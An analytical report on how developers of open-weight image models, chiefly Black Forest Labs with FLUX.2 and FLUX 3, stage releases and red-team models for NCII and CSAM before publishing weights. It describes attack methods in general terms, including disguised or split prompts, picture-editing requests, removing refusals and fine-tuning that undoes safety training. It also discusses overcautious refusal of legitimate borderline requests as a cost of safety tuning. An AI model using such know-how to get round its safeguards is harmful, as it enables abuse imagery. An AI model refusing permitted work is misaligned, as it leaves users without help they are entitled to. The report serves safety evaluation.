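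Black Forest Labs described the purpose of early access more fully with FLUX 3. *FLUX 3* (2026) promised an early access phase before each capability became generally available, for "ensuring smooth rollout, collecting feedback and rigorous safety-testing". The company published results from a model that was still in training, so there was time for feedback to affect the weights. The testers named in its press release (Black Forest Labs, 2026) were Canva, Burda, Magnific, Krea and Picsart, which are design platforms and a publisher. They are well suited to helping with rollout and giving feedback, but safety testing calls for other people, and the press release did not name any.

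The model released for download may also differ from the one early users tried. *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported on 2 October that the full image model was out and that open weights would follow within weeks. On 15 October, Black Forest Labs published the weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein, a separate model that shares the full model's core capabilities. As with Stable Diffusion 3, early use of one model could show what people would ask for, but not how the other would respond.

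### Did the beta users get the weights?

In a private beta, testers may get the model's weights or only access to the model on the developer's servers. A careless or dishonest tester can leak pictures and prompts, but can leak the model only if they have the weights. The main file of Kontext [dev] is 23.8 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

Leaking an early checkpoint of Kontext would have been more serious than the Stable Diffusion leak, because the checkpoint would probably have contained faults that the developers later removed through training.

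Hosted access avoids the risk of the weights leaking, but it normally keeps testers from removing the filters or fine-tuning the model. A reasonable compromise is to give the weights to a few contracted testers who are legally bound to protect them, and to give everyone else hosted access.

It is not known which kind of access the Kontext beta offered. Black Forest Labs called it a "private beta release", but the announcement does not state what successful applicants would receive. The company noted that the model worked with existing FLUX.1 [dev] code, which would matter most to someone running their own copy, but that remark describes the model in general.

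Some companies outside Black Forest Labs very probably had the weights before 26 June. NVIDIA helped to prepare the compressed builds that appeared alongside the originals, and fal had its training service ready. ComfyUI, a program for running image models, supported Kontext [dev] from the first day, although compatibility with the older code may have made that possible without much early access. These were engineering partners and may not have been part of the beta. The same thing happened with the next family, when Cloudflare's *Partnering with Black Forest Labs to bring FLUX.2 [dev] to Workers AI* (2025) announced on launch day that the model was already available on its servers. Each host that is ready on launch day probably received the file in advance, so there is a risk of leaks even when the beta is fully hosted.

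The evidence that some early users received weights is slightly better for FLUX 3. *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a community post on Hugging Face, lists early access as "API + private weights". One early partner, mimic robotics, worked with Black Forest Labs to build a robot-control model on top of FLUX 3. That work required further training, so either mimic had the weights or Black Forest Labs ran the training for it.

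## What do developers test before publishing weights, and what have they found?

Before publishing the weights of its FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs hired the testing firm Cinder to try to make them produce NCII and CSAM. Cinder tested [dev] and four versions of the smaller [klein], a base and a distilled version at each of two sizes (4 and 9 billion parameters). Black Forest Labs published the results on 24 February 2026, when [dev] had been available for three months and [klein] since January. The company had the results when it decided to release the models, but early users had only the model cards, which described the outcome in general terms such as "high resilience".

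### How Cinder tested FLUX.2

Cinder tested early, intermediate and final checkpoints, so Black Forest Labs could see how safety fine-tuning and distillation affected the models' behavior. Distillation needs checking too, because it could undo some of the safety training.

According to Black Forest Labs' card for the 4B base model, outside testers used prompts with text alone, text with one uploaded picture, and text with several pictures. They asked openly for prohibited content in some prompts, and in others they disguised the request or split it into parts that looked harmless. When they uploaded pictures, they asked the models to alter the people in them or to combine the pictures into something prohibited.

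Human reviewers judged the outputs. They also noted how a model had avoided producing a prohibited image, for example by ignoring the request, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. An image model on its own has to draw something, since it can't refuse in words as a chatbot can. The developers used the notes to help plan the next round of fine-tuning.

Black Forest Labs also had Cinder run the same test on popular open-weight models from other companies to estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Someone who can already download a model that readily makes intimate images gains little from another that rarely does. The comparison captures only part of the marginal risk, though, because a new model may also make more convincing images or run on cheaper hardware.

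The company reported that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the other companies' models, and that safety fine-tuning had cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints. The [klein] models had the fewest, which is reassuring because the company expects people to run them on their own computers more than any others. But it did not say whether this was because the safety training had worked better on them or because small models are worse at following complicated requests.

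Some vulnerabilities remained in the final versions. Later tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation around the model could catch nearly all of them, though this helps only if someone runs the moderation.

The improvement between checkpoints is the best public evidence so far that testing before release made an open image model's weights safer. For Kontext, the company had reported outside tests of 21 checkpoints but had given no measure of their effect. *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026), the testing company Alice's case study of its work on FLUX, describes a similar starting point, in which checkpoints without safety tuning were susceptible to requests for sexual images and NCII, but it gives no failure rates.

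### Ten times fewer than what?

Black Forest Labs published a chart that gives each model's violative rate only relative to that of the worst performer, Hunyuan Image 3.0, from the Chinese company Tencent. A model with a twentieth of Hunyuan's rate would have produced a prohibited image for 3% of the prompts if Hunyuan did so for 60%, but for only 0.2% if Hunyuan did so for 4%. The chart would look the same in both cases.

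There is some evidence that other open models have high failure rates. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing apps on Hugging Face by asking each one, in plain words, to undress the person in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the top nine did so. If one model nearly always complies with such requests, another that fails a tenth as often could still fail almost one time in ten. But AI Forensics used a single prompt and Cinder used many, so the AI Forensics result cannot supply the figures missing from the chart.

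Failures fell by between 77% and 98% from the earlier checkpoint to the final version. Black Forest Labs again did not publish how many there were to begin with, or which model improved by 77% and which by 98%.

Black Forest Labs also does not state how many prompts each model was given. It wrote that the evaluations totalled nearly 4,000 prompts, and a note to the chart puts the number at about 3,800, covering both kinds of input and both kinds of content. The company's word "totaling" suggests that this figure is pooled across all the models. The card for [dev] mentions about 2,800 prompts in that model's final test, so the other 1,000 or so may have come from the later tests of [klein], but that is a guess. Models that could not edit pictures were given only the text tests, so their rates come from a different mix of prompts.

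Testing each model on more prompts makes the tenfold ratio more precise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival model fails on 10% of prompts and a FLUX.2 model on 1%. With 3,800 prompts each, that is 380 failures against 38, and the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 7 to 14. With 400 prompts each, it is 40 failures against 4, and the interval runs from about 4 to 28.

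The comparison may also have favoured FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs fine-tuned its models against weaknesses that outside testers had found, and nothing suggests that the other companies had Cinder's findings. If the final test reused earlier prompts or similar ones, part of the gap reflects preparation for that test.

The usual precaution is to keep some tests out of the training process. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss language model from October 2026, used three safety benchmarks to guide training and held back the rest as a check. Black Forest Labs has not said publicly whether Cinder wrote new prompts for its final round.

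Black Forest Labs commissioned the test from Cinder, told it what to cover and published the results itself. Black Forest Labs had an interest in a favourable comparison, and Cinder had an interest in keeping a customer. The figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them because Black Forest Labs published neither the prompts nor the counts.

The prompts amount to a list of attacks, so there are good reasons to withhold them, and nobody could lawfully publish the worst outputs. But a table of the number of prompts and failures for each model would have helped an abuser little, especially as the chart already names the most vulnerable model.

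Academic researchers often disclose more. Other researchers can apply to use the generated images and labels from *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data leads to unsafe images. Its researchers also sent each model's results to the provider before publication. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) offers a public set of 6,432 risky prompts in 14 subcategories, each with an explanation of the risk. Anyone can run the same prompts on any model and compare the rates. But developers can train against a public set, and a good score is then weaker evidence of how the model handles other prompts.

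### What goes into a violative rate

A violative rate depends on choices that a headline figure rarely mentions.

The mix of prompts in a test can affect the result as much as the model does. On one benchmark, Xu and colleagues found that the smaller Apertus model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of requests that used manipulative wording written by people. The combined figure was 26.5% because the test contained many more of the manipulative requests. A different mix could have produced almost any figure between 1.3% and 31.5%. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators, which did relatively well in regulated categories of content but were brittle when prompts were adversarial or ambiguous. Black Forest Labs listed the kinds of attack in Cinder's test but did not report separate results for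 each.

Testers also have to decide how many images to generate from each prompt. When the security company White Circle tested OpenAI's and Google's image generators, it counted an attack as successful if at least one of three images broke the nudity rules, according to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*. If each image independently has a 5% chance of breaking the rules, the attack success rate under that definition is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. Black Forest Labs did not publish Cinder's counting rule.

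The people or programs that judge the pictures make errors too. *No Safe Dose* relies on four automated classifiers, which can label far more images than people could. But in *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that detectors on their own substantially overestimated the practical risk from image models, because they flagged pictures that didn't match the prompt or were too garbled to pass as real. Han and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the picture matched the request and looked plausible. Detectors can also miss a lot, as happened when Wang and colleagues used one on the Stable Diffusion beta.

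Human labelling is therefore a strength of Cinder's test, especially for NCII, where the labeller has to decide whether a particular person is still recognisable. But people can disagree about whether a face is recognisable or how old someone looks, and Black Forest Labs did not publish how often the labellers agreed.

Developers also choose whether to test with filters on, and testing without them is the right choice for an open-weight model. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) disabled all external safety mechanisms to measure the tendency of the model itself. Black Forest Labs does not state outright that Cinder did the same, but it describes moderation as the subject of later tests, which suggests that the main results are for the model without filters.

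A high refusal rate can also be misleading. In November 2026 Alice published ViSAFE Bench, a test of 14 image generators with 1,510 adversarial prompts. Half of all outputs were unsafe, and high refusal rates concealed unsafe images. A model might refuse 60% of requests and produce a prohibited image for most of the others, while another might never refuse but draw something harmless every time.

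Developers can also lower a violative rate by making a model overcautious. An image model that spoils every picture of a person on a beach would score well on Cinder's test but serve its users poorly. Xu and colleagues tracked this problem in Apertus using difficult borderline prompts. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after the first stage of fine-tuning and 81.5% at the end, although it was right to refuse some of them. Black Forest Labs published general quality ratings alongside its safety results, but no measure of how often the safety training ruins a legitimate request.

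Even a well-designed test applies only to the version tested. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reported that White Circle found newer image generators from OpenAI and Google "clearly easier" to defeat than their predecessors. Cinder's results for FLUX.2 are therefore weak evidence about the newer FLUX 3 Image Klein.

### What if a model never failed?

Even if a model produced no prohibited image in 3,800 independent tests, that would not prove that it never fails. This example is hypothetical and is not FLUX.2's result, since Black Forest Labs acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remained.

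If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the "rule of three". With 3,800 tests, the bound is 3/3,800, or about 0.08%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out about 790 failures in a million similar attempts.

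The bound depends heavily on how many tests each model received, so it matters whether 3,800 is a pooled figure. The table shows the bound for several possible numbers of tests, assuming no failures.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 0.08% | 790 |
| 2,800, the number on the [dev] card | 0.11% | 1,070 |
| 950, if 3,800 tests divide equally among text and image inputs, NCII and CSAM | 0.32% | 3,160 |
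| 760, if 3,800 tests divide equally among five models | 0.39% | 3,950 |

All these bounds assume that the tests are independent, which is doubtful even inside a laboratory because testers tend to write several versions of the same idea. If 3,800 prompts consisted of 380 ideas in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of an idea succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 380 independent trials. The bound would rise to about 0.8%, or 7,900 failures per million.

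Real adversaries depart from the assumption much further. They look at what the model drew, change the request and try again, so each attempt depends on the last. They also share what works. If someone posts a request on a forum that succeeds nine times out of ten, a million attempts by people who copy it would produce 900,000 prohibited images rather than 790.

The bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. The 3,800 prompts provide no information about kinds of attack the testers never thought of, and neither would more prompts of the same kinds. A developer looking for unknown weaknesses may therefore gain more from a second team with different ideas than from doubling the number of prompts.

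### Testing weights after modification

Cinder tested the weights as Black Forest Labs meant to ship them, by sending requests and judging the results. Kamachee and colleagues argue that this kind of test is realistic for a closed model but misses much of the risk from one that people can retrain. They say fine-tuned variants, rather than the original models, are a major source of misuse.

Testing a model only with prompts can miss how easily someone could retrain it for misuse. Two models might each produce a prohibited image for 1% of prompts, even though one was trained on almost no nudity and the other was trained on a great deal of it, then given safety fine-tuning to stop it from drawing nudity. Someone misusing the first model would have to teach it something new, while the second may need only a little further training to recover what it learned. Kamachee and colleagues describe most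 current methods of suppressing a concept after training as brittle, and report that a small amount of hostile fine-tuning can partly undo them.

Black Forest Labs attributes the 77 to 98% reduction in vulnerabilities to its safety fine-tuning. A 77% reduction means the earlier checkpoint had about four times as many vulnerabilities as the final one, and a 98% reduction means it had 50 times as many. If hostile fine-tuning returned a model to its earlier state, a model that had improved by 98% could lose a tenfold advantage over its rivals, while one that had improved by 77% would keep some of it. Nobody has published whether fine-tuning would do this to FLUX.2, and people can fine-tune the rival models too.

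Black Forest Labs expects getting round FLUX.2's built-in safeguards to take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models. The filtering of the training data makes this plausible, but Cinder's evaluation did not directly measure it. The lack of a direct measurement matters most for the base versions, which The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing* describes as intended for research and fine-tuning. The page for the 4B base model has recorded more than 229,000 downloads in one month.

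A model's original safety score is a poor guide to the safety of its modified versions. Han and colleagues tested more than 200 image models from Hugging Face, including modified versions of other models, using three attack methods. Many of the modified versions were still fairly safe even without added safeguards, so fine-tuning does not always destroy the original protections. Others were high-risk, including some that openly advertised sexual content and some that looked harmless until the researchers tested them.

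Before releasing Apertus 1.5, its developers made a copy of each release candidate with the refusal behaviour removed. They reasoned that anyone could train away the model's refusals after release, so they had to find out what it could do without them. Apertus accepts text, images and sound but outputs only text, so it cannot produce the images at issue here.

Staff then tested both versions by hand in scenarios involving malicious users, covering topics such as weapons, disinformation and help with child sexual abuse. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, because safeguards can be weaker in languages with less training data. They also gave outside evaluators early access, including to the modified copies. The evaluators included Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. A single risk that was both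 likely and severe could block the release.

On child sexual abuse, the modified Apertus was no more compliant than modified models of the same size that anyone could already download. This comparison directly estimates marginal risk, meaning what an abuser would gain from Apertus beyond what is already available. On weapons, the modified versions gave realistic-looking instructions, but none was enough on its own for assembly at home, and none added to what is already on the web. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its refusals.

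The Apertus developers offer their review report on request but have not published their detailed test criteria, which malicious users could use. Their method also covers only one kind of modification, removing refusals. This does not teach a model anything new, whereas fine-tuning it on harmful material could add abilities that the tests did not find.

Image developers could not rely on limited capability in the same way. A good image editor has to draw human bodies and keep faces recognisable, and those are most of the abilities needed to make NCII. Filtering the training data may leave a model poor at drawing nudity, but Kamachee and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning can always teach the model to do so. The useful measurement is therefore how much time, data and computing power that fine-tuning takes.

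Researchers have begun to measure how well image models resist fine-tuning on explicit material. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method by Abdalla and colleagues (2025) that helped models resist up to 2,500 steps of such fine-tuning while still being able to learn from harmless pictures. A developer could run the same fine-tuning on its release candidate and on rival models, and report how many steps each one withstood. It would have to use lawful adult material as a stand-in for CSAM, because the law limits what testers may create or possess.

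No image-model developer appears to have published such a test before releasing weights. Kamachee and colleagues also found none from the developers of the video generators they reviewed, though they cite Wallace and colleagues (2025) as an example from language models. These tests are becoming more practical. When Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein, LoRA tools were available, along with NVIDIA training recipes that worked directly from the released files. A developer that has such tools ready before launch could also use them to test fine-tuned versions.

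## How do developers decide whether and when to publish the weights?

Testing can show how often a model fails, but the developer must still decide how many failures are too many. Black Forest Labs has not published such a limit for FLUX.2. The company says on its card for the 4B base model that it approved the [klein] models based on the final outside test, in which they resisted attack better than leading open-weight rivals. By this account, it approved them because they failed less often than models people could already download.

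### The argument from marginal risk

The comparison makes sense if a developer is answerable only for the marginal risk of a release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method for assessing open models around this idea. Applied to an image model, the argument for publishing runs roughly as follows:

1. People can already download models that produce NCII and CSAM, and they will still be able to if this release is cancelled.
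2. The harm that counts against a release is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway.
3. In tests, the new model produces prohibited images less often than the models people already have.
4. Someone who wants such images therefore gains little or nothing from the new model.
5. Publishing the weights has benefits, such as research and competition.
6. The developer may therefore publish.

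Black Forest Labs doesn't set out its reasoning in steps, but it used Cinder's comparison with rival models in its decision.

The weakest step is from 3 to 4. People who want prohibited images can choose among all the available tools and will use whichever suits them best. If $u_{\text{new}}$ is the usefulness of the new model to one such person, and $u_{\text{old}}$ is the usefulness of the best tool they already have, the release gives them

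$$\max(0,\; u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}}).$$

If a new model refuses more requests than an older one and is otherwise no better, releasing it adds no risk from someone who already misuses the older model, because that person will keep using it. But the new model may also produce more convincing images, be cheaper to run or be easier to retrain. The violative rate, which is how often a model produces prohibited content, doesn't measure any of these.

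Hardware requirements alone can change a developer's decision about publishing weights. *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's reference setup for Nemotron-Labs-Image, an open-weight generator, calls for four data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. FLUX 3 Image Klein runs on a gaming card with 8 gigabytes. Even if the Nvidia model complied with every request, it would be a poor baseline for judging what Klein offers someone at home.

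Kapoor and colleagues' method covers more than a comparison of failure rates. They ask:

- what the threat is and who would carry it out;
- how large the risk is without open models;
- what defences already exist;
- what evidence there is that open models add to the risk;
- how easily society could defend against the addition;
- what the analysis assumes.

They applied these questions to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

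Kapoor and colleagues also assessed NCII. People were making such images long before open generators, with Photoshop and later with face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models also let people fine-tune a generator on a particular person and share the result with others who have no technical skill. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for NCII and that it seemed hard to defend against. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities.

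Two years later Black Forest Labs used the same concept and reached a much more reassuring conclusion about its own models. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Kapoor and colleagues asked what open image models had added to a world without them, while Black Forest Labs compared FLUX.2 to the world of 2026, which already had such models.

### Small increases and weak baselines

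Each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Tse and colleagues warn that a long series of releases can look acceptable one at a time while the total risk climbs. Suppose that developers publish a model only if it adds no more than 5% (an invented figure) to the risk from everything already available. If every release adds the full 5%, the risk after $n$ releases is $1.05^n$ times the starting risk, so it has more than doubled after the fifteenth. Black Forest Labs alone published five FLUX.2 models between November 2025 and January 2026.

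These increases can occur even if each model has better safeguards than the last. Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX 3 Image Klein has 38% fewer parameters than FLUX.2 [klein] 9B and rates 70 Elo points higher at editing pictures. On the usual Elo scale, that means people would prefer its edits to the older model's about 60% of the time. Most of the people who benefit from the improvement have honest uses for it, but anyone who manages to train the safeguards away benefits too.

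To account for cumulative change, a developer can compare each release with a fixed point, such as the tools available in 2022, as well as with current models. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. Black Forest Labs' published comparison with other companies' models covers only those popular at the time.

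If the baseline models have hardly any safeguards, a new model can be far safer than they are and still fail often. Black Forest Labs' relative rates can't rule this out. Requiring developers only to beat their rivals also gives them no reason to do much better than the worst rival.

The most informative baseline for a staged release may be the same model kept on the developer's servers, because that is the real alternative when the developer decides whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues mention this comparison and caution against assuming that hosted models are safe. Black Forest Labs published part of such a comparison, without presenting it as one, when it reported that ordinary moderation could remove nearly all the vulnerabilities left in the FLUX.2 models. The company can enforce moderation on its own service but not on a downloaded copy, so publishing the weights adds the risk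 from nearly all of those vulnerabilities compared with well-run hosting.

A narrower form of the marginal-risk argument holds despite these objections. Cinder's results are reasonable evidence that the unmodified FLUX.2 models gave abusers little they didn't already have. They are much weaker evidence about modified versions, which Cinder did not test, and they don't show whether the existing level of risk is tolerable.

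### Does one safer model make a difference?

Keeping a model private also has drawbacks, because people who need an open model will build on something less safe if the safer one stays on a company's servers. In February 2026 Black Forest Labs described itself as the only European and American lab releasing frontier open-weight models for visual generation, in competition with China's largest technology firms. Nvidia and the Canadian company Ideogram have since published weights too. Kapoor and colleagues' method estimates the risk of a release but, as they acknowledge, has no way to weigh that risk against the benefits of releasing or the drawbacks of not releasing.

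The strength of this reply depends on who would switch to the safer model. A company building a photo app has good reason to switch, since its customers will get fewer sexual images they didn't ask for, but someone trying to make NCII has good reason to keep using an older model. After Stability AI filtered adult material out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, people who wanted explicit pictures complained that it was useless to them. Kamachee and colleagues report that the company appears to have resumed training on such material with SDXL, its next major model. Publishing a safer model can therefore reduce accidental and casual misuse, but it does not take the older models away from anyone, and customers may punish the developer for it. The reply is also an argument against withholding a model permanently, and has little force against delaying release for a few more weeks of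 testing.

Kamachee and colleagues reject the view, held by some people, that safeguards on new models are a waste of effort because anyone can already download an unsafe one. They call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Their paper is about video generators but draws on the history of image models.

Their main answer is that many people give up when something becomes less convenient. They cite research on digital piracy, which found that removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though determined people could still find the films. Inconvenience may also deter people from making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), since many of those who make it are teenagers with little technical skill. A teenager who would use an easy tool to make images of a classmate may not be willing to spend a weekend learning to fine-tune a model.

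They also argue that early choices have lasting effects. LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, appeared in March 2022, but a version cleaned to address the CSAM in it did not appear until August 2024. By then, developers had used the original to train many models that people still use. If a developer releases a carelessly made model today, other people may similarly be building products with it years from now.

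The piracy comparison is weak because each person looking for a pirated film has to search for it, whereas one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards for everybody. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need to modify anything if a professional team publishes an altered copy they can download. Inconvenience then protects people only as long as altered copies are hard to find, which depends partly on the sites that host them. On balance, Kamachee and colleagues still have the stronger argument, because the existence of one unsafe model shows only that safeguards cannot stop everyone.

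### Choices between everything and nothing

A developer can keep its best model private and still publish a smaller or distilled version. Black Forest Labs did this with FLUX 3, keeping the full image model on its servers and releasing Klein.

A smaller model may be worse at everything, including what abusers want, but more people can run it. It therefore helps that the [klein] models did best in Cinder's tests. Black Forest Labs could have gone further by publishing only the distilled versions of [klein] and keeping back the base versions, which it recommends for fine-tuning. That would have made it harder, though not impossible, for abusers to retrain the model, but also made the release less useful to researchers and artists.

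Black Forest Labs has offered its strongest models only through servers in every generation. When FLUX.2 came out, this applied to [pro] and [flex], according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 with a new multi-reference feature*. The practice mostly delays public access to a given level of quality rather than preventing it. Less than eleven months after FLUX.2 came out, the downloadable FLUX 3 Image Klein rated above FLUX.2 [pro] in the company's own comparisons. Seven weeks after that, the company introduced FLUX 3.1 Image through its API, and the model ranked 14 places above FLUX 3 Image in outside rankings.

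Faisal reports that Nvidia published the weights of its image generator but not the surrounding software, which routes requests, checks the results and repairs weak images. Nvidia obtained its best scores with the full system, so the published weights alone do not match them. The company intends to release the software after legal clearance but has given no date.

A developer can also use the licence to limit what people may do with the weights. Black Forest Labs put three of the five FLUX.2 models, [dev], [klein] 9B Base and [klein] 9B, under a non-commercial licence. *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md* allows testing and charitable work but excludes anything that earns revenue, directly serves end users or trains other models for commercial use. The other two, [klein] 4B Base and [klein] 4B, are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

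The non-commercial licence also requires filters or manual review, which are optional for the 4B models. The 4B card lists prohibited uses, including making NCII, but it also states that nothing on the card restricts the licence. For these two models, the list is therefore only a request from the developer, although the acts it names may still be illegal.

The remaining option is delay, which helps only if people use the time, for example by spending an extra month on another round of attacks and retraining. Black Forest Labs gave up some of its freedom to wait when it promised the Kontext weights in advance. For FLUX 3, it at first promised open weights only for "later this year", and IlSoftware.it's *FLUX 3 Image, immagini fino a 4K e non solo* noted that it still gave no exact date when it launched the hosted image model. A vague promise leaves more time to respond to a bad test result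 than a fixed date would, but it still commits the company to publishing something.

### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Most of these choices also make commercial sense, so on their own they are weak evidence of a developer's motive. A company that offers its best model only as a hosted service can both filter requests and charge for every image.

The FLUX licences seem to be tiered mainly for commercial reasons. Willison (2024), in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API*, described the first FLUX generation as a potentially workable business model, with the smallest version under Apache 2.0, the middle one open for non-commercial use and the best one closed. FLUX.2 has the same three tiers. The company therefore used this arrangement before it published any safety tests and kept it after the tests began.

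The published results don't explain why the 4B and 9B [klein] models have different licences. Black Forest Labs' model card describes the final evaluation in the same words for both sizes. The company says the larger model's non-commercial licence is meant to support outside research and development. There could be an unstated safety reason, since a larger model may make more convincing pictures. But businesses are also more likely to pay for the larger model, and The Decoder reported that they need a separate licence to use it.

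The timing supports the same conclusion. In November 2025 The Decoder reported that [klein] would come out under Apache 2.0. The model was still unreleased and Black Forest Labs was inviting people to join a beta, so the announcement probably came before the final safety test. In January the 4B models came out under the promised licence, but the 9B models did not. Black Forest Labs hasn't said whether it narrowed its promise or added a larger model that the promise had never covered.

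Commercial licences can help safety as a by-product. Under Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, a business that runs [dev] on its own machines must report figures such as the number of images it generates, or install tracking software if Black Forest Labs requires it. When the licence ends, the business must delete the model and anything derived from it. Black Forest Labs designed these terms at least partly to bill customers, but it also learns who is running the model and roughly how much. The terms have no effect on people who never buy a licence.

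Developers also have a financial reason to publish weights. A free model attracts programmers, who build tools around it, and some of their employers later pay for hosting or a licence. Black Forest Labs sells API access to FLUX 3 Image Klein from $0.009 a picture, although anyone can download the same model and run it on a suitable graphics card. According to Sacra's investment-research profile *Black Forest Labs*, the company's revenue was running at an estimated $96 million a year in August 2025, and it signed a $140 million contract with Meta the following month. These estimates don't separate income from hosted and downloadable models, but they suggest that giving some weights away has not stopped the company from selling the rest.

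Selling hosted access first gives a developer a period without competition from free copies and a record of real requests. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and logs that closed developers collect. Outsiders would need to know whether anyone checked the hosted service's logs for misuse and changed the weights as a result to judge whether the hosted stage improved safety. Black Forest Labs has reported changes prompted by contracted testers, but none prompted by misuse on its hosted service.

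### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

The table compares recent releases. "Not reported" means that the developer did not mention the step in its account of the release, but may still have taken it. A dash means that the point was not checked.

| Model | Hosted first or same day? | Beta | Published safety test | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev], November 2025 | Same day | Not reported | General result at release, relative rates three months later | Non-commercial |
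| FLUX.2 [klein], January 2026 | Hosted too, order unchecked | Yes | General result at release, relative rates a month later | Apache 2.0 (4B), non-commercial (9B) |
| Ideogram 4.0, June 2026 | Same day | – | – | Commercial use needs a paid licence |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein, October 2026 | Same day, after the larger FLUX 3 Image | – | – | FLUX Kommunity License |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image, November 2026 | – | – | – | Non-commercial research and evaluation |
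| Qwen-Image 2.1 (Alibaba) | Hosted by October 2026, order unchecked | – | – | – |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 (Tencent) | – | – | Worst result in Cinder's comparison; own tests unchecked | – |

In all three cases where the order is clear, the public got the weights and hosted access to the same model on the same day. For Ideogram 4.0, The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* lists the company's own API and more than a dozen partner platforms alongside the download. Stability AI, by contrast, offered SDXL through its servers for about three months before publishing the weights. With a same-day release, public use of the hosted model can't reveal faults in time to fix them, so any useful testing has to happen privately beforehand or on a different model.

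A step marked "not reported" may still have taken place. The FLUX.2 [klein] model card doesn't mention a beta in its account of the safety work, but coverage of the FLUX.2 launch two months earlier included an invitation to join the model's beta.

More systematic evidence comes from the neighbouring field of video generation. Kamachee and colleagues surveyed ten model families, and none of the families' technical reports mentioned staged deployment. The survey covered general-purpose models published since 2024 with more than 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in a month.

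This finding covers only what developers disclosed, and it probably understates what they did. Kamachee and colleagues read only English-language reports, although some of the developers work mainly in other languages. They also wrote to all ten developers, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied. They said that they had filtered sexual material from the training data and tested for it, but they gave no details, and their technical report mentioned neither step. Two of the ten models came from Stability AI, which had staged releases of its image models, so at least one of these developers knew the practice well.

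Even so, none of the ten reports mentions staging, which suggests that it was not a routine part of releasing a video model. A developer that had delayed its weights to test them could easily have cited the delay as evidence of care. Some might still stay silent because, according to Kamachee and colleagues, companies that disclose more attract more criticism. They also warn that staged deployment may be a heavier burden for academics and small companies. Black Forest Labs had about 100 staff in July 2026, so a company doesn't have to be very large to stage a release, but Black Forest Labs also had more than $450 million from investors.

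### Choosing a release channel by risk

Tse and colleagues provide the most explicit rule for when to stage a release. Their framework, which the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has deliberately made unsafe, and the developer publishes the weights.
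- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, and the developer stages the release, restricts access to vetted users, or hosts the model while it considers publishing the weights.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line set in advance, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

One example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. The company then widened access and opened an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, but the sequence is close to how staged release is supposed to work, with the irreversible step of publishing the weights last and conditional on the tests.

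The framework was written for general-purpose models near the frontier of capability, and parts of it fit image generators badly. Its red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, mass persuasion and loss of control over AI, but not NCII or CSAM. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and community self-governance, for models well below the closed frontier. This is sensible if the danger comes from exceptional capability, but an image model can do serious harm while being far from the best available. People were already making sexualised images of women in large numbers with the crude tools of 2020.

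Other parts apply well to image models. A developer could decide in advance which test results would put a model in each zone, and apply the same criteria to fine-tuned versions as well as the original. Tse and colleagues also recommend testing again whenever the release mode changes. An image generator that passed on the developer's own servers, with filters running, would then have to be tested again before its weights were offered for download.

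## What do hosting partners and model repositories add?

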